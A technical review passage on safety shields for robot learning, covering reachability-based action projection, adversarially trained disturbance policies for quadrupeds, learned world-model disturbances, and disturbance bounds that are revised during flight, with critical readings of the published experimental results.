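When a check fails, the shields described so far switch to the fallback policy, even if a small change to the proposed action would have made it pass. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) instead look for the safe action closest to the proposed one.

An ordinary reachable set doesn't contain enough information for this. Suppose a robot can drive at any constant speed from 0 to 2 m/s for one second, and disturbances can shift it by 0.1 m. It can end up anywhere from −0.1 to 2.1 m, so the set overlaps an obstacle at 1.5 m. The set alone doesn't show which speeds are to blame. Kochdumper and colleagues keep the input in the description of the set:

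position = 1 + α + 0.1β, with α and β between −1 and 1

Here α sets the speed, which is 1 + α, and β is the disturbance. The position must stay below 1.5 m even when β is 1, so α must be below 0.4. If the task policy outputs 1.8 m/s, the shield reduces this to just under 1.4 m/s.

For nonlinear robots, the shield uses polynomial zonotopes, which add products and powers such as α₁α₂ to the terms of an ordinary zonotope and can therefore describe how, for example, speed and steering act together. An optimization program then finds the closest α that is safe for every β. The shield must choose its type of control law in advance, such as constant inputs or inputs that change once halfway, which excludes some safe manoeuvres. The computed sets are also somewhat too large, partly because the program calculates the approximation error for all inputs together. Smaller time steps and smaller sets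 reduce this error but take longer to compute.

The hardware test used an F1tenth car, a model racing car about half a metre long. Kochdumper and colleagues fitted the uncertainty sets to recordings of the car, and most of the margin allows for measurement error. Over the two-second horizon at the top speed of 0.5 m/s, the fitted disturbance in turning rate shifts the car sideways by about 1.3 cm, while the fitted error in measured heading, up to 0.059 radians, shifts it by about 6 cm. On the only course tested, the car crashed into an obstacle without the shield and reached its goal with it.

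In simulated traffic, the margin covered disturbances to the car's motion and every position that other vehicles could reach under the traffic rules. Across 2,000 scenarios, the shield reduced collisions from 10 to 0 and raised the share in which the car reached its goal from 95.35% to 96.25%. The absence of collisions in this sample is compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.15%.

The basic version guarantees safety only up to the end of its horizon, which was 0.8 seconds in the traffic tests. A car at 30 m/s travels 24 m in that time, but needs 56 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². Kochdumper and colleagues therefore suggest requiring the planned path to end in a safe state, or adding a separate planner that takes over when the shield finds no safe action.

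They did require a stop in a simulation of a quadrotor flying through 100 tunnels full of boxes. Both their shield and an earlier one based on random sampling intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps (88%), which left little of the task policy's behaviour unchanged. Their shield's average correction was 1.13 m/s, about 7% smaller than the earlier shield's 1.22 m/s. The earlier shield also keeps the link between the input and the reachable set, but it picks a safe action from random samples, which may not include the closest one.

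### A barrier function without a known safe region

A barrier function can also use the predicted fallback path. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tightens the safety conditions along this path by a bound on how far disturbances can move the robot away from it. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a disturbance estimate to the prediction, so the bound only has to cover the difference between the estimated path and the real one. Both methods still need a region that the robot never leaves under the fallback policy.

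*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) replaces that region with a long horizon. Its filter simulates the fallback policy under many random disturbances and records how close each run comes to a violation. The worst result over all runs becomes the value of the barrier function. At every step, the filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while limiting how fast this value may approach the boundary. This requires the slope of the value, which is unreliable when calculated from the time steps alone, so the filter fits a smooth curve between them.

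Without a final safe region, a short horizon makes the shield unsafe instead of more restrictive. In tests on a simulated Segway, a horizon of 5 seconds overestimated the safe set, and the Segway violated its limits. A horizon of 10 seconds gave almost the same safe set as one of 30 seconds. Designers therefore need to know whether a shield has a final safe region before they shorten its horizon to save computing time.

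The filter guarantees safety only against the disturbances it has sampled. Since the worst disturbance is often an extreme one, Knoedler and colleagues draw some samples from the corners of the disturbance set. The samples may still not include a steady push. If the direction is drawn at random separately for each of 50 steps, the worst of 64 samples typically changes the velocity only about a third as much as a constant push at full strength.

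In simulations of AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale car, Knoedler and colleagues combined several filters with the same planner.

| Filter | Collisions per lap | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without a filter | 4.53 | 80% |
| Hand-designed barrier function | 1.38 | 15% |
| Policy barrier function without disturbances | 1.23 | 12% |
| Robust policy barrier function | 1.13 | 9% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any filter at all, and allowing for disturbances adds a little more. The robust version still collides about once per lap, so it doesn't guarantee safety despite its name.

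The difference was much clearer on a real Crazyflie, a small quadcopter. The filter used a simple model in which the drone accelerates exactly as commanded, and treated the model's error as an extra acceleration. Knoedler and colleagues don't report how large an acceleration they allowed for. With 64 samples, a horizon of 5 seconds and 100 updates per second on a laptop, the drone avoided a virtual collision course in all six flights. With the same settings but no disturbances in the model, it collided every time. This non-robust filter avoided the obstacle only when it limited the approach to the boundary more strictly. The robust filter was safe at every setting they tried, so a designer can adjust how cautiously the drone approaches obstacles without making it unsafe. However, six flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The published results also cover only distance to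 the obstacle, not how much the filter disrupted the planned flight.

### People as a bounded disturbance

A shield can also treat a person as a disturbance, if there is a limit on how fast the person moves. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) do this for a six-joint arm next to a worker. They assume that no part of the worker's body moves faster than 2 m/s, a value from an international safety standard, and that the error in measuring each part's position is bounded. They make no assumption about what the worker intends to do.

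The fallback manoeuvre is a complete stop along the planned path. The program encloses the person and the robot in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends). It enlarges each of the person's capsules to cover everywhere that part of the body could reach before the robot stops. The robot may continue only if none of its capsules touches any of the person's. Otherwise it follows the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. The guarantee has no time limit because a stopped robot counts as safe, even if the person walks into the stationary arm.

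The shield checks the motion every 4 milliseconds, although the task policy chooses a new target only every 200 milliseconds. In the error formula, L is 1 and w is 8 mm per step. At the arm's top speed of 2 rad/s, a stop takes about 0.225 seconds with the strongest permitted braking, so the person's capsules grow by 45 cm. With the gentler limits that apply to normal motion, a stop would take about 1.13 seconds and the capsules would grow by almost 2.3 m, leaving the robot hardly any room to work. Slowing down near people also reduces the margin, because the robot stops sooner.

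In simulations with random goals, an arm without the shield had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, while an arm with the shield had none. Both reached the goal in about 65% of episodes. Another 10% of the shielded arm's episodes ended when the person walked into the stopped robot, and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

In a second experiment, the person always stood on the shortest path to the goal. Without the shield, the policy still collided in about 25% of episodes late in training and never learned to get past the person. With the shield, it learned to move around the person and reach the goal. A collision ended the episode, so preventing collisions gave the policy more opportunity to learn.

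The person's movements in both experiments came from a single motion-capture recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench, with small random changes in position and timing. The success rates may therefore differ with other people and tasks. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the recording, but it assumes that the person stays within the speed limit, which a fast arm swing can exceed. It also assumes that the robot arm follows its planned path exactly, so a real robot arm would need an extra margin for tracking error.

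## Learned worst-case disturbances for a walking robot

When a person pulls a four-legged robot sideways with a rope, the robot must step or brace its legs within a fraction of a second to avoid falling. Few of the shields described so far could protect it. A grid would be far too large, a linear model can't describe feet that touch and leave the ground, and a robot in mid-stride can't simply stop. Researchers at Princeton University and their collaborators therefore solve the safety game approximately, with reinforcement learning. They train one neural network to keep the robot on its feet and another to push it over.

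### The Isaacs equation

The elimination procedure for finite models sorts states into safe and unsafe ones. For continuous states, it helps to give each state a number instead. Let g(x) be the robot's clearance, which is negative exactly when the robot has failed. For a quadruped, this could be the height of the lowest corner of its torso, minus a limit of 10 cm. The value V(x) is the smallest clearance the robot will ever have from state x onwards, if it acts as well as possible and the disturbance does as much harm as possible. V satisfies the Isaacs equation:

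V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d))}

The state one step later is f(x, u, d), and V of that state is the smallest clearance from then on. For each action, the inner minimum takes the disturbance in D that makes this clearance smallest, and the maximum takes the action that makes the result largest. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that result and the present clearance, because a later recovery doesn't undo a fall. Suppose the lowest corner of the torso is now 25 cm above the ground, and the robot can keep it above 12 cm under any disturbance in D. Then g is 15 cm and V is 2 cm. The robust safe set contains every state in which V is zero or more.

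The order of the maximum and the inner minimum matters because it determines whether the robot or its opponent chooses first. Suppose a robot can lean left or right and falls if it is pushed in the direction it leans. If it sees the push first, it can lean the other way and never fall, but if it has to lean first, the opponent can always make it fall. In the Isaacs equation, as in the finite safety game, the robot chooses first, because a real robot has to act before it knows which force it will face during the next time step.

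*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) solves the equation on a grid for a simulated car with five state variables. The grid stores 91 million values, with about 39 positions per variable. At the same resolution, a grid for a quadruped's 36 state variables would need about 10⁵⁷ values.

### Two policies trained against each other

ISAACS is also the name of the training method that Hsu and colleagues propose as a replacement for the grid. It uses three neural networks: a control policy, a disturbance policy, and a critic that estimates how safe the robot will be after a given action and disturbance. Training repeats these steps:

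1. Choose a random starting state and an opponent from a leaderboard of successful earlier disturbance policies.
2. Simulate a game between this opponent and the current control policy, and store what happens at each time step.
3. Adjust the critic so that the two sides of the Isaacs equation agree more closely on the stored data.
4. Adjust the disturbance policy to lower the critic's estimate and, less often, the control policy to raise it.

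The disturbance policy gets more updates because it moves second and should always respond well to the current control policy. The leaderboard keeps the control policy from learning to beat only the latest disturbance policy.

If the control policy is poor, the shield underestimates what the robot can survive and is too cautious. A poor disturbance policy makes the shield unsafe, because it may approve an action after testing it against a mild push when a harsher one would knock the robot over. Training doesn't guarantee that the disturbance policy finds the worst push, so success against it is evidence of safety but doesn't prove it.

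These errors can be measured for the car, because the grid provides the right answer. The car drives on a 1.2 m wide road with obstacles, and disturbances act on all five state variables. In a two-dimensional slice of the state space, the critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. Against the true worst-case disturbance, the learned control policy failed from 10.4% of the actually safe states. In 12% of the states where it failed, a simulated game against the learned disturbance had predicted success.

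### Robust rollouts

Hsu and colleagues restore a guarantee by using only the learned control policy, and only to suggest actions. Their filter simulates the proposed action followed by the policy's actions, without disturbances. The filter then adds a feedback controller to keep the car near this path, and computes reachable sets that account for every disturbance in D, much like the shields that check recovery manoeuvres. If all the sets miss the obstacles and the controls stay within their limits, the car has a safe plan for the whole horizon, even if the networks were poorly trained.

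They compared several filters on 395 starting states, with the true worst-case disturbance attacking the car.

| Filter | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| Critic's estimate is at least 0 | 94% |
| Critic's estimate is at least 0.05 | 100% |
| Simulated game against the learned disturbance | 99% |
| Robust rollout over 50 steps | 100% |

The starting states were favourable, because Hsu and colleagues used only states from which the learned control policy was known to survive. The proof also requires a bound on the error from linearising the car's motion. In the experiment, they enlarged the disturbance set by 5% instead, which may or may not be enough. Without a final safe region, the guarantee covers only the five-second horizon.

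Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) report in *Gameplay Filters* that the robust rollout also makes about five times as many interventions as the ideal filter from the grid. They gave up robust rollouts when they moved to quadrupeds. Their simulator is a physics engine that the filter treats as a black box, and bounding the linearisation error would probably be very hard for a robot whose feet keep hitting the ground.

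### A simulated game before each decision

Nguyen and colleagues tested their gameplay filter on two quadrupeds, a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and a Unitree Go2. During training on flat ground, the disturbance policy could apply a force of up to 50 N in any direction at any point on the torso. The robot failed if any part other than a foot touched the ground.

At runtime, the filter simulates a single game of up to three seconds. The simulated robot takes the task policy's action and then follows the learned fallback policy, while the learned disturbance acts against it throughout. The filter allows the action only if the robot reaches a low, stable stance on all four feet without falling first. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. A separate computer ran these games on one processor core and sent the robot a decision about 3.5 times per second.

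The stance adds a term to the Isaacs equation:

V(x) = min{g(x), max{ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d))}}

Here ℓ(x) is non-negative only in the stable stance, so a high value requires the robot to reach that stance as well as avoid falling. The stance requirement made a large difference on hardware, where policies trained only to avoid falls overreacted and flipped the robot over almost immediately. It also kept the filter safe at short horizons, as the final safe region does in other recovery-based shields. In simulation, a filter with the requirement had no failures when looking only 10 steps ahead, while a filter without it caused more failures than it prevented at short horizons.

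If the simulated robot falls, the filter has found a permitted disturbance that topples it when it takes the action and then follows the fallback policy. A better fallback policy might have prevented the fall. A simulated success proves much less, because the filter tried only one disturbance.

In the hardware tests, a person tugged the walking robots with a rope attached to a force meter. Nguyen and colleagues tested each controller in ten runs. The critic filter in the table switches to the fallback policy when the critic's estimate is too low, without simulating a game.

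| Robot and controller | Runs without a fall | Strongest tug in a safe run | Weakest peak force in a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| S40, gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 70.5 N | 52.7 N |
| S40, critic filter | 4 of 10 | 80.9 N | 40.0 N |
| S40, task policy alone | 0 of 10 | – | 41.4 N |
| Go2, gameplay filter | 8 of 10 | 215 N | 104.4 N |
| Go2, manufacturer's controller | 7 of 10 | 134.7 N | 94.3 N |
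| Go2, task policy alone | 0 of 10 | – | 15.3 N |

With the gameplay filter, neither robot fell at a force within the 50 N limit. But only five of the Go2's runs stayed within the limit, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The manufacturer's walking controller also had no falls in its five runs within the limit. The hardware tests therefore show that the filter makes a fragile task policy more robust, but they don't show that the filter is more robust than a good conventional controller.

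Much of the resistance to tugs seems to come from the stance itself. In a separate test on the S40, the learned recovery policy withstood tugs of 100 to 150 N, depending on the direction, while a simple controller that holds the low stance withstood 140 to 174 N. The learned policy is still necessary because a walking robot has to get into the stance before that controller can help. A recovery policy trained with random disturbances instead of an opponent withstood only 43 to 72 N.

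The filter also helped on a course with a slope and foam mounds, which were not part of the training. The S40 completed all ten runs with the filter and five of ten without it. But the filter slowed the robot, raising the average time to reach the goal from 16 to 41 seconds.

### An adversary trained to defeat the filter

Human tugs are a weak test of a worst-case guarantee, because a person doesn't know which push would do the most harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore froze the filter in simulation and trained a new disturbance policy to find its weaknesses. They ran 1,000 games between the two and did the same for other controllers, using the same starting states.

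The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84% to 89% of games with random disturbances, but in 3% of games against the adversary trained to defeat it. It kept the robot safe in 35% to 45% of games against adversaries trained against other controllers.

The starting states can explain at most part of this low figure. Some of them may be impossible for any controller to survive, but the learned fallback policy, acting alone from the first step, survived 17% of games against the same adversary. So from at least 14% of the starting states, the robot fell with the filter but would have survived with the fallback policy in control from the start. In those games the filter let the task policy continue for too long, which is the error to expect when the disturbance in the filter's own simulation is too mild.

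Random disturbances are an especially mild test here because the disturbance consists of six numbers at each time step. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their filter shouldn't be relied on alone in a system where failure would be unacceptable.

### Making the training converge

A disturbance policy may be weak because its training never settled. When two networks learn against each other, each change in one alters the other's task, and both can cycle without settling. To address this, *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats the critic as a third player, which moves first, followed by the control policy and then the disturbance policy. Each critic update accounts for how the two policies will respond. This requires second derivatives, but with an approximation each update takes only about 1.8 times as long as an ordinary one.

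Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one and the disturbance policy learns sufficiently faster than the control policy. At such an equilibrium, no small change to the disturbance policy makes it more harmful. A very different attack might still be worse, so the theorem doesn't rule out the kind of failure that the purpose-trained adversary exposed.

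In simulated games with a pendulum, the improvement from MAGICS depended on the underlying learning algorithm. With the algorithm later used for the quadruped, the MAGICS controller won 66.5% of games against the MAGICS disturbance, while a controller trained by the standard method won 61.25%. With another algorithm, the win rates were 78.8% and 59.6%.

For the hardware test, Wang and colleagues trained one policy with MAGICS and one with ISAACS, both with forces of up to 50 N, and ran each on a Go2 inside a filter that switches based on the critic's estimate. The robot withstood 25 seconds of tugging with peaks above 120 N with the MAGICS policy, but fell at a peak below 120 N with the ISAACS policy. They don't report how many times they repeated the test, and a person can't tug two robots in exactly the same way, so this is weak evidence that MAGICS is better. The gameplay filter had also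 kept a Go2 upright during a tug of 215 N, using a fallback policy trained without MAGICS.

### What justifies a limit of 50 N

A designer chose the 50 N limit by hand. Nguyen and colleagues defend this practice by comparing it with other engineering. An elevator, for example, must carry every load up to its rated limit, and nobody would accept one that carries 95% of them. They see the limit as a promise to the public about the conditions in which the robot will be safe. If the robot is too cautious, the designer should remove the conditions that don't matter from the set.

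This is a good argument for having a definite limit, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be. A force of 50 N is the weight of about 5 kg, and the people in the hardware tests easily pulled harder than that. The disturbance is also supposed to cover the difference between the simulator and the real robot, and measurements like those on the industrial arm are needed to tell whether 50 N is enough for that. A force on the torso may also represent some errors poorly, such as a slippery floor or a weak knee motor, because these change the forces at the legs.

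A tug's danger depends on its duration and timing as well as its peak force, so the policies may be less robust than the hardware results seem to suggest. The policies withstood peaks of more than twice the force they trained with, but a 120 N pull that lasts 0.2 seconds transfers 24 N·s of momentum to the robot, while the opponent in training can hold 50 N for half a second and transfer 25 N·s. The opponent can also push at the worst moment in the robot's stride. A robot that survives a short 120 N peak could therefore still fall under a well-timed 50 N push.

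Raising the disturbance limit during training might help up to a point. In Hsu and colleagues' car experiments, policies became more robust as the training disturbance grew. But as with the linear filters, there must be a limit above which no strategy works. A designer could look for it by training with several limits and finding the lowest one at which the robot can no longer hold even its stable stance.

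### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

The gameplay filter either accepts an action or hands control to the fallback policy. Oh and colleagues show in their April 2026 study that a filter can disturb the task much less, with the same disturbance set, if it corrects actions gradually. They start from the Isaacs equation and define a value for each combination of state, action and disturbance:

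Q(x, u, d) = min{g(x), V(f(x, u, d))}

The Isaacs equation then becomes V(x) = max over u of min over d of Q(x, u, d). The filter picks the action closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies the robust Q-CBF constraint (CBF stands for control barrier function):

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

The function β(V) is zero when V is zero, increases with V and never exceeds V. For example, if β(V) = 0.9V, V may fall by at most 10% per step.

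If V and Q are exact, this keeps the robot in the robust safe set. A safe state always has a permitted action, because the best action makes the left side equal to V(x), which is at least β(V(x)). Every permitted action also leads to another safe state. For every disturbance in D, the next state's value is at least Q, which is at least β(V(x)), and β(V(x)) isn't negative.

A robot that drives towards a wall shows the difference from switching. The robot can choose any speed up to 1 m/s forwards or backwards, a disturbance can add up to 0.2 m/s, and a time step lasts 0.1 seconds. Its clearance is its distance p to the wall. The robot can always cancel the disturbance, so V(p) is simply p. With β(V) = 0.9V, the constraint becomes

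p − 0.1(u + 0.2) ≥ 0.9p, or u ≤ p − 0.2

The robot may drive at 0.8 m/s one metre from the wall and at 0.3 m/s half a metre from it. If no disturbance actually occurs, it slows smoothly and stops 20 cm away. A switching filter instead lets the robot drive at full speed until it is 12 cm from the wall. The fallback policy then backs the robot away, the task policy drives it forward again, and this repeats indefinitely.

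The smooth filter forbids more actions than the switching filter, but it changes the task policy's actions less, and the robot makes steadier progress. Judged only by the number of permitted actions, the smooth filter would look more conservative. How much a shield restricts the task policy therefore depends on how it intervenes as well as on its margin.

Because the filter uses Q instead of V, it doesn't need the robot's equations of motion at runtime and only has to evaluate neural networks. Computing the exact minimum over d is still too slow, so a learned disturbance policy chooses d based on the state and the proposed action. Oh and colleagues train this policy against control policies from many stages of several training runs, because a disturbance that works well against the fallback policy may be harmless against the actions that the filter considers.

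The filter was tested on a simulated Go2 under forces of up to 50 N. The task policy walked the robot towards a goal, and each controller had 50 trials.

| Controller | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| Robust Q-CBF | 100% |
| Switching filter | 38% |
| Task policy alone | 16% |

The Q-CBF also made much smaller changes to the task policy's actions. The switching filter switched between the two policies so often that the robot hardly moved forward. With exact values, both filters would be equally safe. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the learned values, which do more harm when a filter intervenes only at the last moment.

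The 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. More importantly, the robot was tested against the same learned disturbance policy that the Q-CBF used for its predictions. The gameplay filter did far worse against an adversary trained specifically to defeat it, and the Q-CBF needs the same test. Oh and colleagues prove robustness only against disturbance policies whose network parameters are close to those of the learned policy, and only if the learned policy is locally optimal. They suggest adding statistical calibration or simulated games to check the learned values.

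### Jumping across a gap

A filter that only prevents falls may also prevent the robot from doing its job. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) extends the Q-CBF to tasks in which the robot has to reach a target safely and stay there. The paper's Go2 has to jump across a 25 cm gap, although its task policy only commands forward walking.

The filter uses two values. The first identifies the states on the far side from which the robot can remain safe forever. The second identifies the states from which it can reach one of these without falling or landing badly. The filter applies the second value's constraint before the landing and the first value's constraint afterwards.

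In simulation, a learned adversarial disturbance applied forces of up to 30 N to the robot. The table shows the results of 1,000 episodes with each of three filters, all of which correct actions smoothly.

| What the filter requires | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Also reach the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
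| Also remain safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The filter that only avoids failure kept the robot from crossing and was no safer than the filter with all three requirements. The filter without the last requirement got the robot across, but often let it land in a state from which it couldn't recover. Even the best filter failed in about 13% of episodes. The theory guarantees no failures from suitable starting states only when the values are exact, and here they are learned.

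With the new filter, a real Go2 robot built up speed, crouched, jumped and landed safely. The filter in effect turned a walking command into a jump, which goes well beyond blocking unsafe actions. The theorem guarantees that a successful crossing always remains possible and that the robot stays safe after a good landing. It doesn't guarantee that the robot will cross, since a robot that waited at the edge forever would also satisfy it.

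The same three filters controlled a simulated race car, this time without disturbances. The filter that only avoided collisions completed 98.2% of races safely and overtook an average of one opponent per race. The filter with all three requirements was almost as safe, at 98.0%, and overtook an average of 9.6 opponents.

### Disturbances in a learned world model

For some tasks, a disturbance can't be described as a force. For example, a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate may fail because the spatula has too little oil on it, and the arm's cameras can't detect how much there is. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, published in October 2026, applies the safety game to such tasks. The arm uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action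 will change that state.

The numbers in a latent state have no direct physical meaning, so a small change to them may describe something physically impossible. An opponent free to make any such change could make every action look dangerous. In one of the study's examples, a simulated car sometimes steers the opposite way from its command. Driving straight past an obstacle is still safe, because reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing. But an opponent that can use impossible motion can still make the car appear to turn into the obstacle.

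The method, called LUCID, therefore restricts the opponent in two ways. The world model predicts a probability distribution over next states, and the opponent may replace it only with a similar one. LUCID measures similarity by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the world model also uses in training to compare its predictions with what the cameras recorded. A separate detector rules out latent states that look unlike anything in the training data. Conformal prediction uses recorded transitions to set how much the two distributions may differ, so the designer doesn't have to guess a limit like 50 N. LUCID then trains the robot's policy and the opponent against each other, as for the quadruped.

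On a real Franka arm, a safety filter built this way reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In a second use, the robot considered several actions and chose one that still worked under the worst plausible prediction, which raised its success rate from 35% to 70%. A 13% failure rate is still far from a guarantee. The uncertainty set also contains only the kinds of variation that appear in the recordings, so if every recording used a well-oiled spatula, the opponent cannot represent a dry one.

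## Disturbance bounds revised while the robot runs

A shield with a fixed disturbance set has to allow for the worst conditions the robot may meet, so a drone designed for strong wind stays far from buildings even on a calm day. A shield that estimates the disturbance during operation can adjust its margin. But a safety proof normally covers one fixed bound, so changing the bound can invalidate the proof.

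If the bound shrinks in calm conditions, the shield lets the robot get closer to danger. If a larger disturbance then arrives and the bound grows, the robot may already be outside its new safe set. For example, with a disturbance bound of 0.5 m/s², the robot that brakes at 2 m/s² in front of a wall needs 1.33 m to stop from 2 m/s, so the shield allows that speed at a distance of 1.4 m. If the disturbance then rises to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 m to stop. Even if the shield detects the change at once and brakes fully, the robot hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. Shields that re-estimate transition probabilities during training have the same weakness.

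### Gaussian-process bounds for a quadrotor

*Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) combined the safety game with a disturbance bound learned in flight. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) added a check on whether the learned bound still holds.

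The quadrotor model covers only vertical flight and has two state variables, height and vertical velocity. The disturbance is an unknown extra acceleration d(x) that depends only on the state x, so it is the same every time the drone returns to that state, which makes past measurements useful. The program measures the disturbance by subtracting the acceleration that the model predicts from the drone's actual acceleration.

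A Gaussian process extends these measurements to states the drone hasn't visited. For a single measurement y, and a prior mean of zero, the formulas are short:

mean = ρ y s²/(s² + n²)

variance = s² (1 − ρ² s²/(s² + n²))

Here s is the standard deviation of the disturbance before any measurement, and n is the standard deviation of the sensor noise. The correlation ρ between the measured state and the state of interest falls from 1 towards 0 as the two states get further apart. The disturbance interval at each state is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, so it contains d(x) with 95% probability.

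Suppose s is 1 m/s², n is 0.1 m/s², and the drone measures −0.8 m/s² in one state.

| Correlation with the measured state | Disturbance interval (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 1 (same state) | −0.99 to −0.60 |
| 0.5 | −2.10 to 1.30 |
| 0 (far away) | −1.96 to 1.96 |

The interval becomes narrow only close to the data. At a correlation of 0.5, its lower end is slightly worse than without the measurement, because a strong downward disturbance in one state makes another more likely in nearby states.

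The program calculates the interval at every point of a grid and solves the Isaacs equation with these intervals as the disturbance set. The solution gives each state a new safety value V, and computing it takes about two seconds with two state variables. The task policy controls the drone as long as V is positive. When V reaches zero, the shield applies the action that raises V fastest in the worst case. Fisac and colleagues prefer this strongest correction because the disturbance bound might be wrong, though a smaller correction would be enough if the bound were right.

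The 95% applies to each state separately, so the intervals are probably wrong somewhere. Fisac and colleagues prove that, for any α of at least zero, the drone can still stay forever in the set where V is α or more if the intervals are correct at every state where V equals α. These states form a contour around the safer region. The drone can therefore stay safe as long as the intervals are correct everywhere on one contour between its current state and the edge of the safe set.

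### When measurements contradict the bound

Between updates of the safe set, the program adds new measurements to the Gaussian process and recalculates the probability that the disturbance lies in the old interval. This probability drops from 95% to 83% if the mean has moved by one standard deviation since the interval was computed, and to 48% if it has moved by two. When the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the safe policy takes over, even if the drone is well inside the computed safe set. The task policy regains control once the probability has recovered, for example because the drone has climbed to a height where the model fits better.

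Ideally, the program would calculate the probability that at least one whole contour is correct, which would limit the risk of ever crashing. But this is a joint probability over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 at a time. So in the flights, the program checked only the drone's current state. Passing this check makes it likely that the safe policy can keep V from falling at that moment, but guarantees nothing about later states.

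How long a correct interval stays correct depends on how fast conditions change along the path. Suppose the disturbance is 0.5 m/s² inside its bound, and the disturbance and the bound each change by at most 1 m/s² per metre of height. At a vertical speed of 1 m/s, the gap between them can shrink by up to 2 m/s² each second, so the interval will stay correct for at least another quarter of a second.

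### The flight experiments

The first flight tested the shield with a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s². A learning algorithm had to make a quadrotor alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m, with all control parameters initially at zero. The drone immediately went into free fall, and the shield applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The shield's frequent interventions slowed the learning for a while, because the algorithm could learn little from actions it hadn't chosen. After about 60 seconds, the drone roughly followed its target, and it never crashed.

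In the second flight, the program also updated the bound. It used the first ten seconds of data to compute a new safe set, which took effect at about 12 seconds and was too permissive. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new intervals, and the check triggered the safe policy several times, which kept the drone away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the program computed a third safe set, smaller than the second but larger than the original. After that, the check didn't trigger the safe policy again.

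Here the bound had shrunk too far, and the check prevented a crash. The check also helped when the drone switched to the smaller third set, because it had kept the drone from using all of the second set. The theory doesn't guarantee that a drone will be inside its new safe set after such a switch.

In the last experiment, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter quadrotor with a fixed bound of ±2 m/s² and switched on a fan after about 45 seconds. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with the check, the quadrotor detected the airflow and stayed out of the affected area for the rest of the flight.

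A fan that comes on mid-flight breaks the assumption that the disturbance depends only on the state, so the theory does not cover this success. The success also depended on the fan's position, which made the airflow stronger towards the ground, so the drone could detect the weaker airflow higher up and retreat. A sudden gust just above the floor would have given no such warning. Fisac and colleagues show only one flight with the check and one without, which is enough to demonstrate the mechanism but not to estimate how often it works.

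### A quadruped filter that takes the bound as an input

Recomputing the safe set while the robot runs is practical only with very few state variables. A filter can respond faster if the designer solves the safety game in advance for many different bounds. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) did this for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*. They modelled only the robot's position and heading and treated everything this model leaves out as a disturbance of up to 1 m/s in position and 2 rad/s in heading.

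A neural network was trained to predict the safety value from the robot's state, the disturbance bound and a laser scan of the surroundings. Its training data came from solving the game on a grid for 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles, each with its own disturbance bound. When the estimated bound changes, the network gives the new value immediately.

To estimate the disturbance, the program starts from the robot's position two seconds ago, predicts where the robot should be now, and divides the prediction error by two seconds. It collects these estimates for two seconds, discards the highest tenth and the lowest tenth, and sets the bound to the mean plus two standard deviations of the rest. Discarding the extremes keeps brief sensor errors from making the filter too cautious.

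The averaging also makes the bound slow to respond. Suppose the robot walks from a floor with good grip onto a slippery one, where it slides at a constant 0.5 m/s. The formula gives a bound of only 0.04 m/s after half a second and 0.18 m/s after one second, and the bound takes about two seconds to reach the true value. At its top speed of 2 m/s, the robot covers about 4 m in that time.

If the bound grows when the robot is close to an obstacle, there may be no command that satisfies the safety constraint. The filter then allows a violation but penalises it heavily, so it always returns a command, but that command may be unsafe. Lin and colleagues report that the filter protected a real Go1 in narrow corridors and on rough ground, even when a person deliberately steered it towards obstacles. These tests support the method in practice, but the guarantee still doesn't cover cases where no command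 satisfies the constraint.

### Wind that changes along the flight path

Each value in that network is based on a disturbance bound that stays the same. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) propose Space2Time, a filter that allows for a growing bound. They consider a drone flying between buildings, where the wind differs from place to place. If the wind changes by at most L per metre and the drone flies at M metres per second or less, the wind it experiences changes by at most LM per second. A filter designed for disturbances that grow over time can therefore handle disturbances that vary over space, without a map of the wind.

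The designer also has to specify a fallback region in which the drone can stay safe under the strongest possible disturbance, such as the open air above the buildings. The precomputed value shows whether the drone can get back there before the disturbance reaches its maximum:

time to return = (maximum disturbance − current disturbance)/rate of increase

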